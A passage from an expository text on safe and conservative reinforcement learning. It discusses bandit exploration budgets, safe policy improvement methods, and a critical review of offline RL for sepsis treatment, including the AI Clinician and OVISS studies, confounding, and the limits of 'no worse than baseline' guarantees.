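None of these methods limits how much the operator can lose. Conservative bandit algorithms do, for problems where each decision stands alone. They require that at every time t, with high probability,

total reward so far ≥ (1 − ε) × total reward the baseline would have earned

The user chooses ε. The learner may try something uncertain only if the condition would still hold after a bad result.

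Suppose the old controller earns 10 a day, ε is 0.1, and an untested setting could earn as little as 0. The total after t days must then be at least 9t. Each day with the old controller adds 1 to the surplus, and an experiment could use up 9, so the first experiment can take place on day 10:

- If it earns 0, the total is 90, exactly the minimum, and the learner has to wait nine more days.
- If it earns 14, the total is 104 and the surplus is 14, so the learner can experiment again on day 11. If that second experiment earns 0, the surplus falls to 5, and the next experiment has to wait until day 16.

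Finding better settings therefore allows more exploration, because they add to the surplus. Better knowledge also allows more, because if the data show that a setting earns at least 6, trying it puts only 3 of the surplus at risk. Conservative exploration extends the rule to sequences of decisions. There the learner needs a lower bound on the return of a whole policy, because one bad action can lead to worse states later.

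The rule limits only the total loss, so over a year the budget in this example would allow 36 days with no reward at all. The rule also assumes that running the old controller is always safe, which may not be true if an experiment has broken the boiler.

The SEA algorithm in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) allows no loss. It is designed for tasks such as ranking search results. SEA runs the existing system, trains a new policy on the recorded clicks, and uses importance sampling to compute confidence intervals for both policies. It deploys the new policy only when its lower bound is at least as high as the current policy's upper bound. If the current policy's interval runs from 0.50 to 0.56, a new policy with an interval from 0.58 to 0.70 passes, but one with an interval from 0.54 to 0.74 fails, even though its midpoint is higher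 than the current policy's. After deployment, the new policy takes actions that the old one seldom took, and SEA learns from the results.

According to the theorem, SEA avoids deploying a worse policy at any given time with probability at least 1 − 2δ, or 90% for δ = 0.05. The guarantee is weaker than the theorem suggests, because SEA trains and tests each policy on the same records and repeats the test after every new record. High Confidence Policy Improvement avoids the first problem by splitting the data.

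### Limiting the size of each update

Another way to control the risk is to change the policy only slightly at a time. *Deep SPI* applies safe policy improvement to online learning with a learned model of the environment. For a constant C between 1 and 2, it defines a neighborhood of the current policy π_b, which contains every policy π that satisfies

2 − C ≤ π(a | s) / π_b(a | s) ≤ C

for every state and every action that π_b might take. The two policies must also have the same set of possible actions. In problems with finitely many states and actions, repeatedly choosing the best policy in the neighborhood never lowers the true value and eventually leads to an optimal policy. This requires exact knowledge of how much better or worse each action is than the current policy's average, and a first policy that gives every action some probability.

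With a learned model, the real improvement is at least the improvement in the model minus

ζ = L × (reward error/γ + K × transition error) × [ 1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) ]

L is the average episode length, D is the largest ratio between the new and old action probabilities, and K measures how sharply values can change between similar states in the model. The errors are averages over the current policy's data, so the model need not be accurate everywhere. The theorem assumes that episodes end, that γ is above 0.5, that the model does not spread similar states apart too quickly, and that the network's representation of the states stays fixed during the update.

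It also requires D to be below 1/γ, which is about 1.01 at γ = 0.99. At that limit, raising an action's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 takes almost 400 updates. The permitted loss ζ can still be large. With D = 1.005, episodes of 100 steps and a combined model error of 0.001, ζ is about 30, while the maximum possible return is 100 if rewards are at most 1. Each guarantee is also relative to the previous policy, so permitted losses can add up over many updates.

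The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, builds on PPO, a common online method that removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio. DeepSPI subtracts the model's prediction errors from the estimated advantage of each action, so the same limit also covers changes to the representation. In tests on a standard set of Atari games with added randomness, with eight runs per game, DeepSPI scored higher overall than PPO and DeepMDP, which trains a similar model without limiting its effect on the policy. It beat PPO in about two-thirds of the games, but took 62 minutes per run, compared with 17 for PPO.

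These results do not test the guarantee. The Atari runs used γ = 0.99 and a limit of 0.1 on the change in the ratio, so PPO's objective could reward raising the ratio to 1.1, far above the 1.01 that the theorem permits. At D = 1.1, 1/D − γ is negative and the bound no longer applies. An experiment in a small maze did stay within the theorem's limit. The maze had two corridors whose last cells looked equally good under the current policy. PPO treated the two cells as the same state and earned about 4.8, while DeepSPI learned to tell them apart and earned about 8.

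### Asking an expert instead of exploring

An operator who cannot allow any experiments might instead ask a heating engineer which of two settings is better. *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhou, Luo and Huang, 2026) adds such questions to CQL. Periodically during training, its program, CQ2L, finds recorded states where the policy's action differs most from the logged one. It discards cases where a separate network classifies the policy's action as too unlike the data, then requests a judgment on which of the two actions is better. The preferred action replaces the logged one in the part of the CQL loss that pushes values up.

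The program avoids unfamiliar actions because the expert only compares two actions and does not say how much either is worth. If the expert preferred an action far from the data, CQL would raise its value, and there would be no recorded rewards to check that value against. CQ2L also weakens the CQL penalty where the policy's action is close to the data.

The table compares average D4RL scores after 90,000 questions with those of policies that had 250,000 steps of online fine-tuning.

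| Method | Locomotion (9 datasets) | Mazes (6) |
|---|---|---|
| CQL, offline only | 79.1 | 49.0 |
| CQL, fine-tuned online | 82.4 | 67.6 |
| SPOT, the best fine-tuned method | 88.1 | 76.4 |
| CQ2L, with expert answers | 91.4 | 75.8 |

The expert was the value function of a stronger policy, not a person. Zhou, Luo and Huang had trained that policy with a method that includes online learning, so exploration still had to happen first. A human engineer who took ten seconds per question would need 250 hours and would sometimes be wrong, and the researchers did not test the effect of wrong answers.

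### Policies meant to adapt

Ni and three co-authors argue that if a policy will keep learning after deployment, offline training should produce an adaptive prior instead of a fixed policy. An adaptive prior is a starting policy judged by how well it can improve rather than by its immediate return.

They argue that a conservative policy gives almost no probability to actions that are missing from the log. Online training with a limited budget mostly changes how often the policy takes actions it already takes, so it still leaves out the missing actions, including good ones. If the heating policy gives setting 7 a probability of 0.0001, there is only about a 10% chance that it tries the setting in 1,000 decisions. With a probability of 0.05, it would try the setting about 50 times. Ni suggests that the drop at the start of fine-tuning may occur because developers did not design the policies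 to adapt.

In this view, a good prior uses the history of what has happened, tries uncertain actions and changes course when they fail. NEUBAY, the method described earlier that has no explicit conservatism, is a first attempt to train one. Ni extends the argument to language models, which developers often train on a fixed set of examples before using reinforcement learning.

Some evidence suggests that the right amount of caution in offline training depends on whether the task will change online. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found in four controlled settings that optimistic offline policies did best after fine-tuning on a changed task, while pessimistic ones did best when the task stayed the same. The paper's algorithm, HiP3, therefore trains a pool of policies that balance predicted return and uncertainty differently.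 During online learning, a bandit algorithm chooses a policy at each step based on the current state, and HiP3 fine-tunes the chosen policy.

An operator could limit losses from the trials by combining an adaptive policy with an exploration budget. In the heating example, the budget would let the policy try a setting whose effect is unknown only about once every ten days until one of the trials succeeded.

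## Treatment policies learned from hospital records

In intensive care, a single bad experiment can kill a patient, so researchers have used hospital records to learn treatment policies offline. A common test case is sepsis, an infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Its treatment includes intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Doctors disagree about how much of each to give and when, so the records show different choices for similar patients.

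### How the AI Clinician works

The AI Clinician recommends doses of both treatments. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, developed it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions in MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston teaching hospital. They took five steps:

1. For each patient, they took up to 72 hours of data from around the onset of sepsis, with 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. They summarized these data in four-hour steps.
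2. A clustering algorithm sorted the summaries into 750 groups of similar ones, which became the states. Death and discharge were two further states.
3. They divided the doses of each treatment into five levels: none, and the four quarters of the doses that doctors gave. Combining the two treatments gave 25 actions.
4. The reward was 100 at the end of the record if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. There were no other rewards, and γ was 0.99.
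5. They estimated transition probabilities by counting, left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and computed the best policy for the resulting model.

They repeated this 500 times with different clusterings, using 80% of the admissions each time, and evaluated each policy on the rest by weighted importance sampling. They then tested the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. Its estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. It recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. The paper concluded that the policy's choices were, on average, reliably better than the doctors'.

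An improvement this large is hard to believe. Without discounting, the value is 100 times the difference between the survival rate and the death rate, so the two estimates correspond to death rates of about 8% and 22%. With discounting over 14 steps, the average in the training data, they correspond to about 1% and 17%. The real death rate in these hospitals was 16%, so a rate of 1% would mean that the policy prevented roughly nine in ten deaths by changing the doses of two common treatments. According to the same paper, attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years.

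### What doctors know and the record omits

A patient can look much sicker to a doctor than is recorded, and the doctor can treat accordingly. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but half are severely ill and half only mildly ill. A high dose helps both groups, and doctors give it mostly to the severely ill.

| Patients | Deaths with high dose | Deaths with low dose |
|---|---|---|
| 500 severely ill | 160 of 400 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
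| 500 mildly ill | 5 of 100 (5%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| All 1,000, as recorded | 165 of 500 (33%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

The low dose looks far better in the record because the patients who got it were healthier. A policy that gave everyone the low dose would raise the number of deaths from 255 to 300. This problem is called confounding, and the hidden severity is a confounder.

Neither pessimism nor a statistical test before deployment would prevent this mistake. Each dose has 500 records, so these methods would treat neither dose as uncertain. Importance sampling would estimate the low-dose policy's death rate at 18%, because it assumes that the doctors chose doses using only the recorded information. More records of the same kind would make this estimate look more certain without correcting it.

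The AI Clinician's 48 variables include many measures of severity, which reduces confounding. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, point out that no statistical check can confirm that a record contains every confounder. Deciding whether it does requires medical judgment about what doctors act on.

Excluding patients can introduce bias too. The AI Clinician's developers left out patients whose doctors appeared to have withdrawn treatment, so that the policy would not learn from end-of-life decisions. They identified these patients partly by death within 24 hours of the end of the data. Similar patients who survived after coming off vasopressors remained in the dataset, which can make stopping these drugs look safer than it is.

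### How few patients the estimate uses

Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, trained a similar policy with 750 states and 25 actions. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had received exactly the treatments the policy recommended, so the effective sample size was 25. These patients averaged 3.7 time steps in intensive care, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

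The AI Clinician's evaluation avoided weights of zero by assuming that doctors would follow the policy 99% of the time and spread the remaining 1% evenly over the other 24 actions. This makes little difference, because a step with the recommended action still gets about 2,400 times the weight of a step with another action that doctors had taken equally often. The estimate therefore depends mainly on patients whose treatment matched the policy at almost every step.

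Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, warned that in the published results, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that only the healthiest patients match such a policy, because they needed neither treatment. They argued that the AI Clinician does not benefit from this effect, since it recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave.

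The explanation is convincing for the no-treatment policy, but it also means that this evaluation method can rank a dangerous policy above the doctors' own. If a policy recommends more vasopressors, the patients whose treatment matched it may still be atypical in other ways, and the short stays in Gottesman and colleagues' experiment suggest that they often are.

Jeter and colleagues also argue that a policy can score higher by choosing different treatments from the doctors' in the hardest cases, which then drop out of the estimate. The weights would correct for this by counting the remaining hard cases more heavily if the states fully captured severity and there were plenty of data. With a few dozen matching patients and some severity unrecorded, the correction is unreliable.

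The 2018 paper's second piece of evidence was that patients whose doses were closest to the recommended ones had the lowest death rate. The death rate formed a U shape when plotted against the difference between the given and recommended doses. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for their own policy, for one that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. All three plots were U-shaped, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and most recommended doses are small compared with the largest recorded ones, so almost any policy appears to do best among patients who received small doses.

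Averaging the difference between the given and recommended doses over a patient's whole stay adds another error, as Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge. A patient who first got a liter more fluid than recommended and then a liter less counts as having received the recommended amount.

In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) advise readers of such studies to ask how many patients effectively contribute to the estimate of a policy's performance. They conclude that hospital records are better suited to refining existing practice than to discovering new treatments, because a policy close to the doctors' own matches the recorded treatment of more patients.

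### Coarse steps and a single reward

Within four hours, a patient's blood pressure can plummet, a doctor can give a vasopressor and the pressure can return to normal. The four-hour summary may then show normal blood pressure and a vasopressor, and Jeter and colleagues warn that the policy could learn to give the drug to patients who do not need it. Komorowski and colleagues concede that four hours is coarse and call it a compromise with the available data.

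How patients are grouped into states also affects the recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues trained policies with 100 states and changed only the random starting point of the clustering algorithm. The new policies agreed with the original one 26% of the time. Agreement fell to 14% with 200 states. Two policies that picked among 25 actions at random would agree 4% of the time.

Komorowski and colleagues defended the AI Clinician's model by simulating 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. The death rate was 22.47% in the simulation and 22.5% in the real data, and the average length of stay was 14.5 steps in the simulation and 14.4 in the real data. This match is not evidence that the model predicts what other doses would do, because a model built by counting transitions reproduces the averages of its own data almost automatically.

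The only reward comes at the end of a patient's record, after many doses. Suppose raising one dose in one state lowers the risk of death from 20% to 19%. In a direct comparison, more than 12,000 patients would have to receive each dose before the difference reached twice its standard error. The AI Clinician's training data contained about 197,000 time steps for 18,750 combinations of state and action, or roughly ten time steps per combination. The Bellman equation helps by estimating a dose's value from the states that follow it, which have more data, but ten time steps give only a rough idea of which states will follow.

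Jeter and colleagues wanted rewards for short-term goals such as normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that survival is what matters to patients, that randomized trials had found no difference in deaths between blood pressure targets, and that improving short-term measurements can worsen survival. More frequent rewards would make learning easier, but the policy might then learn to improve short-term measurements rather than survival.

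### Advice where the data are thinnest

Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat these patients aggressively and many still die, so aggressive treatment has poor recorded outcomes. Hardly any go untreated, so the data do not show how much worse they would do without treatment. The policies therefore favor the rarely tried option, as Q-learning did with the untried burner setting.

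Jeter and colleagues reported something similar from their own version of the AI Clinician, trained on 5,366 patients with one-hour steps. It recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that one patient proves nothing. The objection is fair, so the example does not show how the original AI Clinician would have behaved.

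Komorowski and colleagues also point out that the AI Clinician chooses only from actions that doctors took reasonably often. Doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and 5% of the time or less in the other 237. An average state has about 260 records, so 5% is only 13 records. They agree that the system was far from ready for clinical use and needed prospective testing.

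### Penalizing known hazards

In a later paper, three of the AI Clinician's developers joined safety engineers to test it for specific dangers. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four hazardous decisions:

- giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure
- giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient with high blood pressure
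- giving no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure who probably lacks fluid
- giving the maximum amount of fluid to a patient with normal blood pressure who already has too much

Researchers trained a new version of the AI Clinician, subtracting 30 points from the reward for each hazardous decision in the data. Over 984,269 time steps, doctors had made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The original AI Clinician recommended 20,079, and the new version recommended 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the doctors made.

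Most of the hazardous recommendations remained because a penalty discourages an action without forbidding it. All four hazards depend on recorded measurements, so a program could check for them and block the hazardous recommendations, much as the shielding method described earlier removes dangerous actions.

Some of the doctors' decisions may not have been mistakes. The doctors gave little or no treatment in 54% of the cases with very low blood pressure, and did so more often when the patient was otherwise less ill. Festor and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were doing relatively well.

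The estimated value was 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the new one and 0 for the doctors. On the 2018 scale, a value of 0 would mean that at least half of the doctors' patients died, but in fact under a quarter did. The counts of hazardous decisions are therefore more informative than these values.

### Treatments to avoid

Identifying treatments that doctors should avoid may require less of the data than finding the best one. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, call a state a dead-end if the patient will die whatever the doctors do next. Their method learns a value function with a reward of −1 for death, no other rewards and no discounting. The value Q_D(s, a) is then minus the probability of death after treatment a, even with the best possible care afterward. The policy must satisfy

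π(a | s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

If a treatment has a value of −0.8, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. A treatment that is certain to lead to a dead end has a value of −1, so the policy must never choose it.

The method doesn't have to rank the acceptable treatments, but it still learns from confounded records. In the two-group example, the high dose would get a value of −0.33 and the low dose −0.18, so the rule would restrict the better treatment more. The method also cannot detect the danger of a treatment that doctors never tried.

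### Bounds on hidden bias

Analysts can calculate how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to change the conclusion, even though they cannot remove it. One approach is to assume that the confounder changes a patient's odds of getting a given dose by a factor of at most Γ. In the two-group example, half of the patients got each dose, so the recorded odds are even. With Γ = 1.5, each patient's true probability of getting the dose they received lies between 40% and 60%, and the importance weight lies between 1.67 and 2.5.

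In the worst case, patients who died have the highest weight and survivors the lowest, and the best case is the reverse. At Γ = 1.5, the death rate is between 13% and 25% for the low dose and between 25% and 42% for the high dose. The two ranges meet at 25%, so for any larger Γ the analyst can't tell which dose is better. In the example, doctors gave the high dose to 80% of severely ill patients, so the true Γ is 4.

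The ranges widen quickly when there are many decisions. If hidden information can affect all 14 decisions in a stay by a factor of 1.5, and each recorded choice had a probability of one half, the highest possible weight for a patient is about 290 times the lowest. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) therefore develops bounds for cases where hidden information affects only one of the decisions.

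### Agreement with doctors

Researchers continue to test new offline methods on sepsis records. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, adds a penalty for unusual treatments to implicit Q-learning (IQL). The program treats each recorded state and action as a point and measures its average distance to the ten nearest points. The 30% of records with the smallest distances get no penalty. If U is the standardized distance beyond that cutoff, the program subtracts

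λ (2 − 1.5/(1 + U)) U

from the recorded reward, where the user sets λ. The penalty is 1.25λ at U = 1 and about 4.9λ at U = 3. The program calculates all penalties before training, so they add almost nothing to the training time. On one Hopper dataset, the penalty raised IQL's average score from 80.1 to 98.9 and cut the standard deviation between runs from 21.8 to 5.3.

The sepsis experiment used 25 combinations of doses, as the AI Clinician does.

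| Measure | IQL | IQL with density penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Same action as the doctors | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Same action in the last few steps of a stay | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| Estimated gain over the doctors' actions | −0.017 | 0.014 |

Wanjari interprets these results as safe improvement over the doctors, but none of the three measures shows whether patients would benefit. Agreement shows that a policy resembles current practice, including its mistakes. For patients who died, agreement in the last few steps means choosing what the doctors chose shortly before death. The estimated gain comes from the method's own value function, so it has the weaknesses of any value estimate from training. A density penalty also doesn't correct for confounding, since the outcomes of common treatments can be misleading too.

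*Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that its method achieved the highest return of the algorithms compared in 50 simulated runs from the starting conditions of held-out patients. The comparison is only as reliable as the simulator, and a simulator fitted to hospital records can reproduce their confounding.

### Better outcomes in past records

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), addressed a narrower question than the AI Clinician did. Its patients had septic shock, a form of sepsis with persistently low blood pressure, and were all already on norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor. Each hour, the policy decided whether to add a second one, vasopressin. The reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, organ function, lactate (a sign of poor circulation) and the norepinephrine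 dose.

The researchers trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of these patients, and doctors started it in 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine (median 0.20 instead of 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute). After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in the hospital were 19% lower when the doctors' decisions matched the policy (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

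This is an association in past records, and it depended on details of the analysis. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or weighted every part of the reward equally. With γ = 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. Two checks for false associations found none. One tested whether matching the policy predicted death in odd rather than even hours.

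OVISS also reports an E-value, which measures how strong a confounder would have to be to explain the whole association. For a common outcome, analysts can approximate the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio. Writing R for its inverse, here 1/√0.81 ≈ 1.11,

E = R + √(R(R − 1)) ≈ 1.46

A hidden factor could explain the result if it made patients 46% more likely to die and 46% more likely to receive care that differed from the policy. For the weaker end of the confidence interval, increases of only 27% would be enough. The policy had no information about the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it, and either could be such a factor.

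Rimawi (2025) argues in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* that survival depends more on how ill patients are when they start vasopressin than on the exact timing. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, says OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than doctors do. Earlier randomized trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths, as The Bottom Line's *OVISS* notes, but they did not identify the best time to start it.

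Reviews can describe studies of past records as if they had tested a policy on new patients. The OVISS researchers used only existing data and call for randomized trials before doctors use the policy at the bedside, but *Transforming sepsis management* describes OVISS as a prospective validation study.

### Tests on patients

Researchers have tested some learned policies on patients with diabetes, whose frequent glucose readings show the effect of a dose within hours. In *Optimized Glycemic Control of Type 2 Diabetes with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained an insulin policy on hospital records and tested it on 16 hospital patients. Average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per liter, with no severe episodes of low blood sugar. The trial had no control group, so some of this improvement might have happened under ordinary hospital care. Jafar and colleagues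 (2024) also reported clinical results for a system that advises people who inject insulin several times a day. The randomized REINFORCE trial used reinforcement learning to personalize messages encouraging patients to take their medication, rather than to choose doses.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios to study how the AI Clinician's suggestions for treating sepsis affect what doctors prescribe. Such an experiment does not measure the effect on patients. The OVISS researchers plan to use their model in real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*.

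A randomized trial would avoid confounding by assigning patients at random to the policy's advice or usual care. About 40% of the patients in the OVISS test data died in the hospital. If following the policy really lowered the odds of death by 19%, that share would fall to about 35%. A trial would need roughly 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if doctors often ignored the advice.

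## Does no worse than the baseline mean safe?

Papers on safe policy improvement usually call a policy safe if it performs no worse than the one it replaces. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, for example, say that an update is safe if it does not reduce the performance of an existing system, such as a doctor's first prescription. Tenants or patients who hear that a system is safe expect something else, namely that it won't hurt them. Getting from the guarantee to that conclusion takes six premises:

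1. The baseline is acceptable.
2. The return records the harms that matter.
3. Expected return is the right measure of performance.
4. The environment stays as it was.
5. The data satisfy the assumptions of the guarantee.
6. The guarantee holds over repeated use.

### An acceptable baseline

A policy that matches a dangerous baseline is itself dangerous. SPIBB is especially prone to this problem because it keeps the baseline's choices wherever data are scarce, including in rare emergencies. The shielding method of Galesloot and colleagues also corrects the baseline, but only for dangers the user has labeled.

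The algorithm finds dangerous actions by putting an interval around each estimated transition probability. The half-width is √(ln(2/δ_T) / (2N(s, a))), where δ_T is the permitted failure probability divided by the number of possible transitions. An action counts as safe if its worst-case chance of failing to reach a target safely is below a threshold θ. Galesloot and colleagues set θ to 0.2 in three of their four test problems and to 0.01 in the ghost maze.

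One of the test problems has 50 states and about 800 possible transitions. At an overall failure probability of 0.1, the confidence interval's half-width is 0.70 after ten records of an action and 0.22 after 100. An action that could lead straight to a trap therefore needs more than 120 records to pass, even if it never does so in the data. If no action passes, the program allows the one that comes closest to passing and any others that come nearly as close. The safety theorem doesn't cover this fallback, because it assumes that some action always passes. Yet shielding helped most on small datasets, where the fallback is most likely to be needed.

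The threshold also doesn't account for risks the policy has already taken. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of immediate disaster and is otherwise harmless. It passes at θ = 0.2 every time, but a policy that takes it ten times has a 65% chance of disaster.

Galesloot and colleagues judged safety by a policy's return. Only unsafe states had negative rewards, so a negative return proves that the policy sometimes enters one. In Frozen Lake, a simulated grid with holes in the ice, shielded methods almost never produced a policy with a negative return. With little data, neither shielded nor unshielded policies reached the goal, but the shielded ones avoided the holes. In three of the four problems, the average return with shielding stayed above zero for every dataset size. However, a policy with a positive return may still sometimes enter an unsafe state.

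### Rare harms and average returns

Suppose the old heating controller earns a reward of 0.90 a day and never causes harm. A new one earns 0.95 a day, except on one day in 1,000, when it bursts a pipe, which the operator scores as −1. Its expected daily return is 0.999 × 0.95 − 0.001 = 0.948, so with enough data it passes any valid test against the baseline. Over 100,000 days of operation across many buildings, it would burst about 100 pipes.

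A trial might not reveal the problem either. The chance that the new controller gets through 1,000 days without a burst pipe is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The log is even less informative, because the old controller never burst a pipe.

The operator could increase the penalty, but the score for a burst pipe would have to be below about −49 to bring the average down to 0.90. Returns would then cover a range of about 50 instead of 1.95. With Hoeffding's inequality, keeping the same margin would take about 650 times as many episodes.

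A separate limit on the frequency of harm, as in the Seldonian framework, prevents fuel savings from offsetting damage to the pipes. But no finite dataset can show that the new controller's rate of harm is zero, like the old one's, so the operator has to choose a tolerance. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 days takes about 3,000 harm-free days under the new controller, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

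Seldonian algorithms can reject an unsafe policy, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that they cannot regulate a model that someone else has already trained. The paper's method regulates such a model by rejecting some of its proposed actions so that the expected risk stays within a limit. This limits the average risk, whereas a Seldonian guarantee limits how often the procedure returns a system that breaks the user's constraint. For example, a 1% limit on expected risk would permit a procedure that produces a harmless system nine times out of ten and one with a 10% risk otherwise.

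### A separate bound for each objective

A policy can also raise a combined score by using less fuel while making everyday comfort worse. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) instead requires the new policy to do at least as well as the baseline on each objective, within a small tolerance. The user's weights only determine which of the policies that meet this requirement to choose.

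In Satija and colleagues' version of soft baseline bootstrapping, the policy must stay within the error budget in every state and look at least as good as the baseline there on each objective, under the estimated model. The bound on the loss comes from a theorem whose proof Scholl and colleagues later corrected, so the bound needs the same correction. Satija and colleagues also adapted High Confidence Policy Improvement by dividing δ among the objectives. With five objectives and δ = 0.05, each bound has an error rate of 0.01, which takes about 54% more trajectories for the same Hoeffding margin. Conflicting objectives are a larger problem, because there may be no policy that improves one without worsening another.

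The experiments used 100 random grids with pits. A policy failed if it took longer than the baseline to reach the goal or entered more pits. Maximizing a weighted sum of the objectives failed often, however much data there was. Checking each objective in the estimated model, without allowing for sampling error, failed often when data were scarce. The two methods with separate bounds kept the failure rate below the permitted 10%, although loosening the error budget raised it.

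They also used the sepsis records from the AI Clinician study and added a second objective that penalized treatments doctors had given fewer than ten times in the same state. The table shows the results when the user put all the weight on survival.

| Policy | Estimated survival return | Penalty for rare treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Survival only, no separate bounds | 97.7 | 27.6 |
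| Soft bootstrapping with separate bounds | 66.1 | 13.4 |

Nearly all the apparent gain in survival disappeared with the separate bounds. That gain was already doubtful because these estimates rely on the same confounded records as the AI Clinician's. Rare treatments are not necessarily harmful, so the second objective measures distance from usual practice more than danger.

In 722 of the 750 states, doctors most often gave no vasopressor. The usual approach of maximizing survival alone recommended a vasopressor in 562 of these states, while a policy with separate bounds and equal weights did so in only 93. The bounds do not account for the whole reduction, because with equal weights even the method without bounds satisfied both constraints.

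### Environments that change

Even small changes in the environment can undermine a guarantee based on old data. Let ε_P be the largest change between episodes in an action's transition probabilities, adding up the absolute changes over all next states. If rewards stay the same and are at most R_max in size, Chandak and colleagues show that a policy's expected return can change from one episode to the next by as much as

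γ R_max ε_P / (1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.95, R_max = 1 and ε_P = 0.01, the limit on the change is 3.8, while returns range from −20 to 20. In one example, the change reaches the limit.

They therefore assume that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend over time. Their algorithm, SPIN, searches for a candidate on one part of the data and tests it on the rest in four steps:

1. For each past episode, it uses per-decision importance sampling to estimate what the candidate would have earned.
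2. It fits a curve to these estimates and extends it to a future episode.
3. It flips the signs of the fitting errors at random and refits the curve many times, which gives a confidence interval for the forecast.
4. It does the same for the current policy, and deploys the candidate only if its lower bound is above the current policy's upper bound.

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system in which the user's interests changed with the seasons. The table shows how often each method violated the safety condition; the intended limit was 5% of the time.

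| Method | No change | Slow change | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Test that assumes no change | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The test that assumed no change was least safe when change was slow, because it treated outdated results as reliable. When change was fast, the estimates were so noisy that the test rarely approved anything. SPIN also achieved larger gains than this test whenever the environment changed. In a diabetes simulator where the patient's sensitivity to insulin varied, the two methods achieved similar gains, but only SPIN kept its failure rate near the target.

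SPIN assumes that performance never changes abruptly, so it could handle a boiler that gradually loses efficiency but not the installation of new windows. It also assumes that the policy's own actions do not cause the change, which would be false if tenants responded to a new controller by buying electric heaters. SPIN still only compares the new controller with the baseline, so if the boiler deteriorates under both, the new controller can pass while the rooms become too cold.

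Sometimes the mismatch exists from the start, as when an operator trains a controller on one building's log and installs it in another. Zhang, Farhat and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Robustness*, use what they call double pessimism, which lowers value estimates both for limited data and for possible differences between the environment that produced the log and the one where the controller will run. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had analyzed a version of this idea for logs with partial coverage.

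Suppose a burner setting warmed the first building 90% of the time. The controller subtracts 5 percentage points for sampling error and 10 for differences between buildings, so it plans for 75%. More records from the first building can raise that figure to at most 80%, because they contain no information about the second. The operator has to choose the 10-point allowance without data.

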